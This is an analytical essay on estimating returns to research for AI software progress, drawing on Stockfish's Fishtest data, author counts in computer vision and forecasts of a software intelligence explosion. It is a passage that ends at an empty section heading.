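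In an invented example, a lab's wage-deflated budget grows tenfold in ten years while the share spent on tools rises from 10 to 40 percent. Spending on research itself grows by a factor of only 6.7. Software efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.30 a year, and the growing stock of tools has the same effect as an extra 0.07 a year of growth in research labor.

| Input used | Growth of input per year | Estimated r |
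|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, without the stock of tools | 0.23 | 1.30 |
| Whole budget plus the stock of tools | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Budget without tool-building, plus the stock of tools | 0.26 | 1.15 |

The correct return to research labor with the tools held fixed is 1.15. An estimate that leaves out the stock of tools is too high, and one that includes it without removing the engineers' salaries is too low. The correct estimate requires knowing how much of each year's budget went into tools, which the totals that Bloom and colleagues use do not show. The same overlap arises in firm studies that build up a stock of research capital from past budgets.

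Dividing by wages creates another problem when equipment is a large part of the budget. Computing gets cheaper while wages rise, so the measure understates the growth of real input and overstates r. The error is larger for an AI lab than for a seed breeder.

Bloom and colleagues examined many more fields than they reported. They often could not find a research series that matched the improvement, as with artificial light, and they reported the cases in which they felt most confident. In those cases, therefore, most of the relevant research happened in places they could identify. AI software may more closely resemble the fields they dropped, because it draws on chip design, mathematics, open-source tools and academic work that no lab's budget includes.

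### The declining ability of the average researcher

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that Bloom and colleagues failed to adjust for researchers' ability. Total spending on researchers equals the price of a unit of ability multiplied by all the ability employed. The average wage equals the same price multiplied by the average researcher's ability. Dividing spending by the average wage therefore cancels the price and leaves the number of researchers. To adjust for ability, an analyst would have to divide by the price of a unit of ability, which can't be calculated from the average wage without knowing the average researcher's ability. In the US data, spending divided by wages and the number of researchers grow at similar rates.

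Ekerdt and Wu estimate the missing adjustment from earnings. According to their figures, the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. In their model, people differ in ability and choose whether to attend college and whether to go into research. If the most able people enter research first, growth in the number of researchers lowers their average ability and makes their earnings more unequal. Earnings among researchers did become more unequal over the period.

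Using survey data that follow the same people over time, Ekerdt and Wu found that people who moved in or out of research earned about 6 percent less than those who stayed in it. The movers are probably people for whom the choice was close, so the gap suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that average ability among researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mostly because college education expanded. In a July 2026 appendix, they put the fall at 52.6 percent for the period to 2021 (Ekerdt and Wu 2026). They also report that scientists and engineers in a younger cohort scored lower on a standardized test than those in an older cohort, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, although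 Ekerdt and Wu note that differences in experience could partly explain this.

With a plain headcount, Ekerdt and Wu get a value equivalent to β = 1.8, or r of about 0.56 if λ = 1. Allowing for the fall in researchers' ability multiplies the predicted long-run growth rate by 1.85. That rate is proportional to r, so r rises to about 1.03, which is the return to researchers of constant ability.

The 2026 appendix shows that the estimated fall in ability, and so the size of the correction, is especially sensitive to changes in the spread of earnings. If pay became more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability, the model would exaggerate the fall. Ekerdt and Wu found the same widening among researchers under 35, which makes it less likely that older researchers earning income from past inventions caused it. Their figure covers sixty years of expanding college enrollment, so it does not apply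 directly to AI labs that hired from an existing pool of specialists within a few years.

Accounting for organizational capability moves the estimate in the opposite direction. A 49 percent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, while the number of researchers grew by about 3.1 percent a year. If improvements in organization contributed a little over a third as much as the growth in headcount, they would cancel the correction and return r to 0.56.

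### Replicating the US estimate

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to Bloom and colleagues' annual US data from 1948 to 2014, allowing for random variation in productivity. Their best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which gives r = 0.245. Both exponents are very uncertain, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51.

To measure the uncertainty in r, they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of them, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Among the other 94, the median r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. The apparent precision of this estimate depends on assuming beforehand that research has a positive effect.

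Without that assumption, the data cannot rule out λ = 0. A standard test comparing the full model with one in which research has no influence gives a p-value of 0.13, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If research had no effect, the data would still show an apparent effect at least this strong about 13 percent of the time. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data offer only weak evidence that this input affects productivity.

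A result that cannot rule out zero does not show that research has no effect. The two series rose together so closely that even a strong effect would be hard to detect, and anything else that rose steadily, such as the quality of management, could explain the productivity growth equally well. The estimate of 0.25 therefore depends on a prior belief that research spending drives productivity, and only the ratio comes from the data.

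The result also strengthens a 2021 criticism by Guzey and co-authors, who argued that the findings of Bloom and colleagues do not survive reasonable changes to the input measure, especially for Moore's law. A good fit to the data would have been some reason to prefer the chosen input. A different input could raise or lower r, depending on whether it grew faster or more slowly than the original. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited on the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found ideas getting harder to find. This supports a positive β in other countries, but with the same uncertainty about the input.

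Recent work on inventors suggests that λ may have changed. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) report that teams produce 80 percent of US patents, up from 45 percent in 1976, and that inventors have become more concentrated in large firms. In their model, this happened because teams became more productive relative to people working alone, which lets a firm gain more from adding inventors. If so, an estimate that averages over the whole period understates λ, and therefore r, for a large firm today. But if firms became better at teamwork over those decades, part of the progress came from that improvement, and adding inventors without improving teamwork further would yield a lower return than the historical ratio suggests.

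## Test volume as the input: the Stockfish chess engine

A research budget combines people, equipment and tools in one total. The open-source chess program Stockfish has a more direct record of research activity. Since 2013, its developers have tested their changes on Fishtest, a shared public system that logs every test. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input and estimated r at about 0.83, slightly below the feedback threshold. Epoch AI gives this figure more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the data are the best available.

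### How a change gets into Stockfish

A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. A developer with an idea for improving the search or the scoring writes a patch, a small change to the code, and submits it to Fishtest. Volunteers' computers run a background program that downloads the current engine and the patched one, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results.

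In the first round of games, each player gets ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Promising patches go on to a second round, with about a minute per player. Both rounds use sequential testing, which checks the running score as games come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the patch. The gains being tested for are tiny, and a patch that makes the engine 1 percent faster has nearly an 85 percent chance of passing the longer round.

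Most patches to Stockfish fail testing. For version 15, the team tested nearly 13,000 patches and kept 200, or one in 65. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before that release, or about 75,000 per patch. At about a minute of processor time per game, an average test would take one processor core nearly two months.

### From playing strength to software efficiency

Chess engines, like human players, have Elo ratings, and an engine rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 64 percent. Erdil and colleagues convert ratings into software efficiency by asking how much faster the old version would have to run to match the new one. They assume that a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so 100 points count as a doubling. The constant matches a measurement in *Useful data*, a page kept by Stockfish's developers, where 1 percent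 more speed adds 1.43 points in the longer games.

The developers recommend that figure only for speedups below about 5 percent. They also tested a large speedup directly, and an engine with eight times as much thinking time beat an otherwise identical engine by 218 points. Under the formula, 218 points would equal a 4.6-fold gain in efficiency. The constant would have to be about 105 for the formula to give an eightfold gain.

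This matters because r is inversely proportional to the constant. A smaller constant scales up the logarithm of efficiency by the same factor at every date, which lowers β and leaves λ unchanged. Replacing 143 with 105 raises the estimate of r from 0.83 to 1.13, across the threshold.

The right constant may also fall as the engine gets stronger. In long games, version 17 beat version 14 by 164 points, and giving version 14 eight times as long recovered only 118 points. The Stockfish developers estimate that version 14 would need about 16 times as long to match version 17, while the formula gives a factor of 3.1. Version 17 came out after Erdil and colleagues collected their data, so these matches are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. If the formula undercounts later gains more than earlier ones, some of the undercounting will be attributed to ideas becoming harder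 to find, and the estimate of r will be too low.

In fast games, the same two versions are evenly matched at a factor of about 6, so efficiency in chess has no single value. Erdil and colleagues raise this difficulty for software in general, since an innovation can save more computation on large problems than on small ones.

### The estimate

The efficiency series has 255 measurements, and the test counts are daily. Erdil and colleagues used the same method as for the US data, except that they allowed for occasional large upward jumps as well as small fluctuations, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020. They chose the parameter values that made the observed series most probable.

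| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With λ at 0.39, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 percent. The range within two standard errors of r is about 0.53 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with returns above the threshold even without changing the Elo conversion.

The Stockfish data rule out λ = 0 (p = 0.004), unlike the US productivity data (p = 0.13). λ and β are easier to separate here because tests and efficiency rose together much less closely than US research and productivity did. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. It gave the later data about 16 times the probability that a model with no effect of testing did, which they consider a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent cut so that the 2020 jump fell in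 the first part, because with an earlier cut the result would have depended on which model happened to allow for larger jumps.

Efficiency grew at 55 percent a year and the number of tests at 23 percent, so the naive ratio is 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This ratio is a valid shortcut only if the growth contributed by the input balances the rising difficulty of research. The input contributed 0.39 × 23, or about 9 percent a year, while difficulty rose by 0.48 × 55, or about 26 percent. According to the fitted law, Stockfish was therefore improving much faster than the growth in testing could sustain, and the pace should have been slowing toward 0.825 × 23, or about 19 percent a year. With a small λ, most progress comes from running tests year after year, whether or not their number rises, but the naive ratio counts that progress as an effect of the rise.

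The fit does not establish that testing caused the improvement. Developers may submit more patches when the engine seems easy to improve, and volunteers may donate more computing time to a project that is winning. Economists address this by looking for an instrument, something that changes the input and affects the output only through that change. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found nothing suitable. They warn that the resulting bias could go in either direction and could overturn their finding that testing matters.

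### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with rules that experts had written by hand and tuned on Fishtest. That August, developers added NNUE, a neural network designed to run quickly on ordinary processors. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the method came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and people from several programming communities helped bring it to Stockfish. Stockfish gained 93 Elo points in the network's first large test. In a tournament of very fast games between releases, version 12 finished 174 points ahead of version 11. Each of the previous four releases had gained between 32 and 96.

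The test count includes the work of adapting the network to chess and tuning the engine around it, but not the years of shogi programming that produced the idea. The statistical model has no separate term for outside discoveries. In its equation, more tests speed up the whole random process, including its jumps, so the network counts as a chance discovery that more testing made more likely. Stockfish's developers did need Fishtest to confirm the gain, but more tests of hand-written rules would probably not have led them to the network.

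The 93-point jump inflates the naive ratio only modestly. Spread over ten years, it accounts for about 6.5 of the 55 percentage points of annual growth, and without it the ratio would be 2.1. A single jump affects the fitted estimate less, because the fit can treat it as noise. The next three releases may have affected the estimate more. Each added more than 70 points in the same tournament, although by the Jones law a much more efficient engine should have been harder to improve. Continued fast progress after a jump lowers the fitted β and raises r. If the network had opened up a new set of improvements, part of the increase in r is due to work on shogi.

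Stockfish continued to receive outside help after the jump. Its networks learn from positions that another program has evaluated, and by version 16 the Stockfish team was relying on data from Leela Chess Zero, a rival open-source engine. The training data for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, included more than 100 billion such positions. The number of tests excludes both Leela's evaluations and the computing time spent training networks, so an analyst who extended the series to the present would have to account for them.

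### What the number of tests measures

A completed test requires a developer's idea, donated computing time and a system that brings the two together. The number of completed tests can rise because more people write patches, volunteers connect more machines, or the system wastes less machine time. The count measures the throughput of an organization, and Erdil and colleagues did not separate how much each of these sources contributed to its growth.

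A count of active developers over the same years would help to do so. If, for example, their number had grown by 10 percent a year, more than half of the 23 percent growth in tests would have come from additional tests per developer, and a naive ratio based on headcount would be 5.5 instead of 2.4. Fishtest's public records could support such a comparison. Even in its early days, Fishtest had a page listing every user and the number of games each had contributed, as lucasart pointed out in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*.

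The testing system improved. In 2013, Marco Costalba wrote in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework* that spreading games across many machines was meant to shorten the wait for results and increase the number of tests. By Stockfish 16, the system could use tens of thousands of processor cores at once. The Stockfish 15 announcement named Fishtest's maintainers and called their work essential to the project's success. With version 17.1, the Stockfish team described reliable testing resources as key to progress.

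The test count reflects these gains in organizational capability, H, only to the extent that they produce more tests. It misses improvements that make each test more informative. For example, in the long games between versions 14 and 17, 62 percent of game pairs ended level with one set of opening positions and only 15 percent with another, so testers who switch to the second set learn more from the same number of games. The count also misses any improvement in the ideas being tested, which can come from developers looking up what others have already tried.

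Fishtest's overall contribution is hard to estimate because the series starts when Fishtest does, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first twelve months, which suggests a large effect. However, a participant in the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* noted that the rival engines Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast, and that good testing frameworks had become available in those years. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from testing changes systematically, which a small private team could also do.

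Houdini's author had argued much the same when Fishtest was new. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, he called mass testing a "necessary evil" that anyone could do, since a couple of inexpensive servers could play 100,000 games a day. He thought the real challenge was coming up with ideas that made the program stronger. The neural network is evidence for his view. But a developer can't build on a gain of one or two points without being able to tell it from chance, and much of Stockfish's progress consists of such gains.

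### Adding AI developers

The estimate of 0.83 is the return to completed tests. It equals the return to developers only if doubling the number of developers would double the number of completed tests and the tests would be just as useful. If the number of tests instead rises as the number of developers to the power σ, the return to developers is 0.83σ, or about 0.41 when σ is one half. If volunteers' machines are already fully occupied, extra developers only lengthen the queue, and the return to developers is close to zero. Even the higher estimate of 1.13, from the alternative Elo conversion, stays above the threshold only if σ is at least 0.89.

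An AI system might write a patch in minutes, but testing the patch would still take two months of processor time. On fixed hardware, running AI developers would also leave less processor time for tests. Better versions of Stockfish do not shorten the tests, because each game runs for a set time and a more efficient engine uses that time to search further. If anything, testing takes more processor time as the engine improves and the remaining gains shrink, since detecting a gain half as large with the same reliability takes about four times as many games.

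One advantage of the chess data for studying AI feedback is that Stockfish's gains reduce the computation needed to run the program. This kind of saving fits the simple feedback model best, whereas Epoch AI's computer vision and reinforcement learning estimates concern training. Chess also has an unambiguous measure of success, and the data track changes in the pace of improvement over about a decade, while the other software estimates each rely on a single average growth rate.

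But Stockfish is one narrow program that was among the strongest engines when the series began. Its developers pursue a single goal and use a standard test to decide whether a patch advances it, while researchers at AI labs pursue many goals, often disagree about how to measure them, and run experiments that can cost far more than a chess test. Returns may be lower in a mature program like Stockfish than in a young field with easy gains left. They may also be higher than in a field where results are harder to check, since Stockfish can use almost any good idea that someone submits. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as only weak evidence against accelerating growth, and only if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

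AI developers could also choose better patches to test. Only one test in 65 succeeds, so there is plenty of room for improvement. If AI developers doubled the success rate without reducing the improvement from each successful patch, Stockfish would improve twice as fast with the same number of tests and the same machines. The historical data are little help in judging how likely that is, because the fitted λ describes what happened when people ran more tests, not when they chose them better.

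## Author counts in computer vision and the projection to AI researchers

Most areas of AI have no daily record of research like the one Stockfish's developers kept, so analysts often count the people who publish instead. Erdil and colleagues did this for four fields of software. Their estimate of the returns to research in computer vision, about 1.4, became the starting point for a prominent forecast of how fast AI systems would improve their own software.

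### One growth rate for each field

Computer vision programs interpret images, and reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest mix of foods that meets a nutritional standard.

For each field, Erdil and colleagues took the average doubling time of efficiency from earlier work. They then counted how many different people had written papers that the OpenAlex database labels with the topic. Vision papers were counted only if they had both the computer vision and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) labels.

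| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Naive ratio | Median r | 90 percent interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

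Multiplying the doubling time for efficiency by the naive ratio gives the doubling time for the number of authors. In vision, this is 1.45 times 9 months, or about 13 months. Vision and linear programming have similar naive ratios, even though efficiency grew about eight times as fast in vision, because the number of vision authors also grew much faster.

Some of the efficiency figures are weak. Erdil and colleagues based the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers on a study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years. The highest of the four estimates therefore depends on Moore's law. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much experience a program needs to learn a task, which can fall even if the program uses just as much computation.

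### What one data point can show

One average growth rate is not enough to determine λ, β, θ and the amount of random noise, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. This method starts from a probability distribution over the unknowns, called a prior, and shifts weight toward the values that make the observed growth likely.

Their prior was deliberately vague. It gave λ and β a median of 1 each and put r between 0.027 and 37.5 with 90 percent probability, so the top of the range was about 1,400 times the bottom. After one observation, the range for vision narrowed to 0.82–2.42, with the top about three times the bottom.

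The ratio became this precise, but the interval for λ in vision still runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 22 percent at the low end and more than sixtyfold at the high end. This uncertainty matters for any forecast in which the research workforce suddenly expands, because the immediate effect depends on λ.

Much of the narrowing also comes from an assumption in the prior. Erdil and colleagues set it so that efficiency and the number of authors would typically both grow exponentially, and under that condition r equals the naive ratio. The vision estimate of 1.44 is therefore almost the same as the naive ratio of 1.45. For Stockfish, which had a long data series, the naive ratio was almost three times the fitted value, a gap that would not have shown up in a single average.

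One data point also cannot show whether the number of authors affects progress at all, since the prior allows only positive values of λ. Erdil and colleagues say the results are useful if author counts measure research input well, and that the exercise still demonstrates the method if they don't.

### What a count of authors misses

If the number of authors doubled every 13 months for ten years, it rose almost 600-fold. Vision research as a whole probably grew far less. Many people already worked on vision in 2012 with other methods and entered the count only when they switched to deep learning. Counting them as new researchers exaggerates the growth in research input and makes the estimate of r too low.

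Other omissions make r too high. In 2012, a researcher training a neural network on graphics chips often had to write much of the code herself. Free software frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch later reduced this to a few lines, and researchers began to share trained networks that others could adapt. An author in 2022 could therefore try more ideas in a month than one in 2012, but both count as one author.

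Datasets matter only to the extent that they changed, because a resource that stays the same affects θ but not r. ImageNet, the labelled image collection on which much of the field measured its progress, already existed in 2012, but the larger collections that followed added to the input over time. Hardware changed the most, as chips became faster and labs bought more of them.

The count also ignores differences between institutions. A student with one graphics card counts as much as an employee of a company with thousands of chips, a scheduler to share them and engineers to keep them running. Those engineers may never be listed as authors. If a growing share of authors worked at such companies, research per author rose, and part of the rise came from organizational capability.

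The vision estimate would fall from 1.45 to the feedback threshold if all these uncounted inputs together had contributed 45 percent as much as the growth in authors. They could easily have done so in a decade when tools, data and computing power all improved. The switch of existing researchers to deep learning could offset much of this effect, and the author data do not show which error was larger.

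### From 1.4 to 1.2

In its first report on the subject, Forethought compared the pace of AI software progress with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster. It put the most weight on language models, whose training efficiency doubled about every 8 months. Allowing for gains made after training, it settled on a doubling time of about 6 months.

In the follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden make a forecast by adjusting the vision estimate of 1.4 in five steps. They consider that estimate the best-quality data on the question.

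| Step | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable systems | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Systems improve further after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

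The first adjustment converts savings in training into research labor. Such savings tend to produce better systems rather than more copies, and Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as these savings. They choose 2, since small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

The second covers improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning it on examples, writing better prompts and adding software that lets it use tools. Davidson and Houlden expect these gains to be large but think they may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a judgment.

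The third adjustment accounts for computing power, which the author count left out. Researchers have had more of it for experiments every year, but in this scenario the supply is fixed. Davidson and Houlden make only a modest deduction because they think the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a lab can do has not risen.

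This argument substantially affects the estimate under their own model. The model gives labor and computing power equal weight, so reducing the return from 4 to 3 implies that the relevant computing power grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. If it had grown equally fast, the return at this step would be 2, and the final figure would be about 0.8.

The fourth adjustment concerns easy gains at each new scale of hardware. When labs get much larger clusters, researchers can invent methods for a scale at which nobody has worked before. They lose this source of progress if hardware stops growing. To estimate its size, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch's 9-month doubling time for vision with a 16-month figure from OpenAI, which found that the training computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If they had used OpenAI's figure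 as the output measure from the start, the author count would have given an r of about 0.8 instead of 1.4.

The last step assumes that software is ten orders of magnitude from its ultimate limits and that r falls steadily from 1.7 to zero on the way there, dropping by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden expect three such improvements by 2030, which would lower r to 1.2.

None of the five adjustments accounts for organizational capability. They deduct for only one uncounted input, experimental computing power, although the same reasoning applies to shared frameworks, lab infrastructure and management. Every adjustment scales the return proportionally, including the last, which reduces the remaining return by 30 percent, so correcting the original 1.4 for organization would change the final figure by the same proportion. If tools and management contributed 20 percent as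 much as the growth in authors, the final 1.2 would fall to 1.0. The full correction applies only if organization stops improving once AI systems do the research.

To allow for error, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with equal probability for equal percentage changes. This gives about a 58 percent chance that r is above 1.

They also calculate a version that counts only savings in running an AI system, not greater capability. The vision figure then falls to about 1, because more efficient training does not proportionally reduce the computing power needed to run a system. Including techniques that shrink a trained model raises it to between 1 and 2, and Davidson and Houlden conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this version omits the deductions for fixed experimental computing power, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns, which together cut the main estimate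 from 4 to 1.2. Deductions in the same proportion would leave between 0.3 and 0.6 here. The case for acceleration therefore relies heavily on converting greater capability into extra researchers, which is among the most speculative steps.

### The initial speed-up

The speed of progress when AI systems first take over the research is a separate question from whether progress then accelerates. Davidson and Houlden imagine a lab that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. The thinking devoted to research immediately rises 900-fold, while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

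One of their methods uses the Jones law, with exponents of 0.5 for both labor and computing power. Researchers who think 30 times as fast therefore speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Extra researchers working in parallel help less. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many speeds up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. The two effects together give a factor of about 15. Using 900 times as many researchers at human speed would instead give a factor of 7.7.

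Other methods gave a similar spread. Five AI researchers' survey answers about the same scenario imply that software progress would speed up by a factor of about 10. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total came to 28. In interviews for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power, and their answers led to an estimate of 21. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

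The scenario assumes that people no longer delay the work, as they do in labs today, to understand the results, check that the system is safe or assess legal risk. If a committee still met once a week to allocate chips, researchers thinking 30 times as fast would experience the wait as 30 weeks. The people surveyed may have allowed for such delays, but the formula has no term for them.

At the median values, the initial jump speeds up progress much more than the feedback that follows. With the return r at 1.2, each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5 percent faster, and r falls as software nears its limits, dropping below 1 a sixth of the way there. The feedback therefore raises the pace by well under a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight from the initial jump. If r were 0.8 instead, each doubling would slow progress by only about 5 percent, so research would remain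 several times faster than today for many doublings.

Over the whole range of inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten.

### Extrapolating to a much larger workforce

Davidson and Houlden extrapolate from the total research that went into AI software and the total progress that resulted, without modeling how AI systems would invent algorithms or generate training data. They say that, as far as they can tell, this does not bias the results in either direction. The approach helps account for organizational capability, because past progress already reflects whatever tools and management contributed, so nobody has to list those contributions separately. But if organization stops improving, the forecast overstates the speed of progress.

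They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. It assumes that progress follows smooth trends, with neither a new paradigm nor a sudden stall, and that more efficient training will keep improving capabilities as much as it has so far. It also holds hardware constant, which is conservative because labs would probably keep buying chips.

A more basic objection is that the forecast applies the Jones law far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it. The number of vision authors may have risen almost 600-fold, but that took ten years, and the newcomers joined many institutions with their own managers and equipment. The forecast adds 900 times as much labor to a single lab at once. An average growth rate over a decade contains almost no information about the effect of such a jump. Davidson and Houlden allow the combined exponent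 on parallel labor to lie between 0.15 and 0.6, so 900 times as many researchers at human speed could mean a speed-up of 3 to 59 times.

Even that range assumes that the exponent stays constant however large the workforce becomes. With an exponent of 0.3, ten billion times as many researchers would always work a thousand times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible. His report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

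Trammell proposes adding another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. The research effort that counts is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current technology can coordinate.

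To express the consequences with the Jones law, suppose the ceiling on usable effort rises as A^κ, where κ measures how quickly better software improves coordination. Once the ceiling binds, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λκ−β), and growth accelerates only if κ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. This gives three cases like those in Trammell's report. If κ is at least 1, coordination keeps up with the AI workforce and the usual result holds. If κ is between 1/r and 1, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. If κ equals 1/r, growth stays exponential. With r at 1.2, κ would have to be above 0.83 for growth to accelerate, so when the return is only slightly above the threshold, coordination can lag only a little behind the AI workforce.

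Parallelization technology is part of organizational capability, but it causes a different kind of error from leaving out growth in H, which distorts the historical estimate of r. A limit on parallel work that never constrained past research does not show up in the data, so the estimate can be correct for human research yet fail for a much larger AI workforce. Trammell's judgment is that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical growth rates provide one-sided evidence. If efficiency grew more slowly than research input, fully automated research would not accelerate, but if it grew faster, the outcome still depends on how quickly coordination improves.

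AI researchers could start with a large advantage because every copy can begin with the same knowledge, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling substantially, but only once. After that, a rapidly growing workforce could reach the new ceiling too. Experiments also contain sequential steps that extra chips cannot shorten. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them explore fewer ideas than a thousand different people would.

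Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and record how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The ceiling is the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how far investment can raise the ceiling. This would measure organizational capability more directly than any author count.

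Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also models the whole research system, including people, infrastructure and organizations. In his model, small gains amplify themselves when the boost they give to later research exceeds the rise in difficulty. For the simple feedback version of the Jones law, the ratio of those two quantities is r. The model adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, since a lab has to evaluate a new method, train a system with it and deploy that system. However much research a lab does, a small lead cannot grow faster than ln(r) divided by the delay. With r at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the limit is about 44 percent a year. A lab could raise this limit by shortening its development cycle, which is largely a matter of organization. Burtsev notes that existing data do not separately identify the strength of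 the feedback or the fraction of each gain that survives the process.

### A check from growth at AI labs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a rough estimate based on language-model labs rather than computer vision. He judged that their algorithms become 3 to 4 times as efficient each year. The number of people working on capabilities roughly triples, but he counted this as a doubling because he assumed that newer hires are less able on average. He then reduced the factor to 1.6 because people work in parallel. Computing power grows fourfold.

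To divide the credit, he guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly. This implies exponents of 0.4 for computing power and 0.6 for labor. Combined research input then grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or 0.84 a year. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the return to both inputs together is 1.25/0.84, or 1.5. With computing power fixed, only the labor part of the feedback remains, and the return is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. (Greenblatt's first calculation contained an error, and he accepted this correction.)

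That figure treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as a doubling of AI labor. Greenblatt later thought the gain in labor was closer to fourfold, because more efficient training also makes systems more capable. This change doubles the return to 1.8. Davidson and Houlden made the same adjustment, so the two estimates are not fully independent. The conversion from efficiency to labor determines whether each estimate is above or below the threshold.

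Greenblatt's method includes computing power from the start and uses data from the labs that matter most, although many of his inputs are guesses. It gives no weight to organizational capability, because the exponents on labor and computing power already add up to 1. Holding organizational capability fixed would lower the return of 1.8 to the threshold only if improvements in tools and management had contributed about 80 percent as much as labor and computing power together. The return of 0.9 is already below the threshold.

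## Papers, staff and compute as inputs to language-model progress

Greenblatt had to guess how much of the labs' progress came from computing power, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to estimate it from one lab's budget. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, they estimated the returns to research on language models twice. Using the number of published papers as the input, they got 1.89. Using OpenAI's staff and computing power, they got about 0.96, or 0.32 if computing power stops growing.

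### Counting papers

For the first estimate, Ho and Whitfill counted the papers that OpenAlex labels with both natural language processing and deep learning. They used papers as a stand-in for researchers because more productive researchers tend to publish more. They had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they used the Bayesian method that Erdil and colleagues had applied to computer vision. The 90 percent interval for returns to research is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the feedback threshold. For vision they got 1.26 (interval 0.73 to 2.09), slightly lower than the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues found by counting authors.

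The interval for language models is based on the assumption that papers measure the input correctly. The estimate of 1.89 would fall to 1 if uncounted inputs had contributed 89 percent as much as the growth in papers, and the lower end of the interval would fall to 1 if they had contributed 7 percent as much. Computing power alone could account for that. Ho and Whitfill also point out that much AI research consists of training models, which a count of papers doesn't measure directly.

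### OpenAI's staff and computing power

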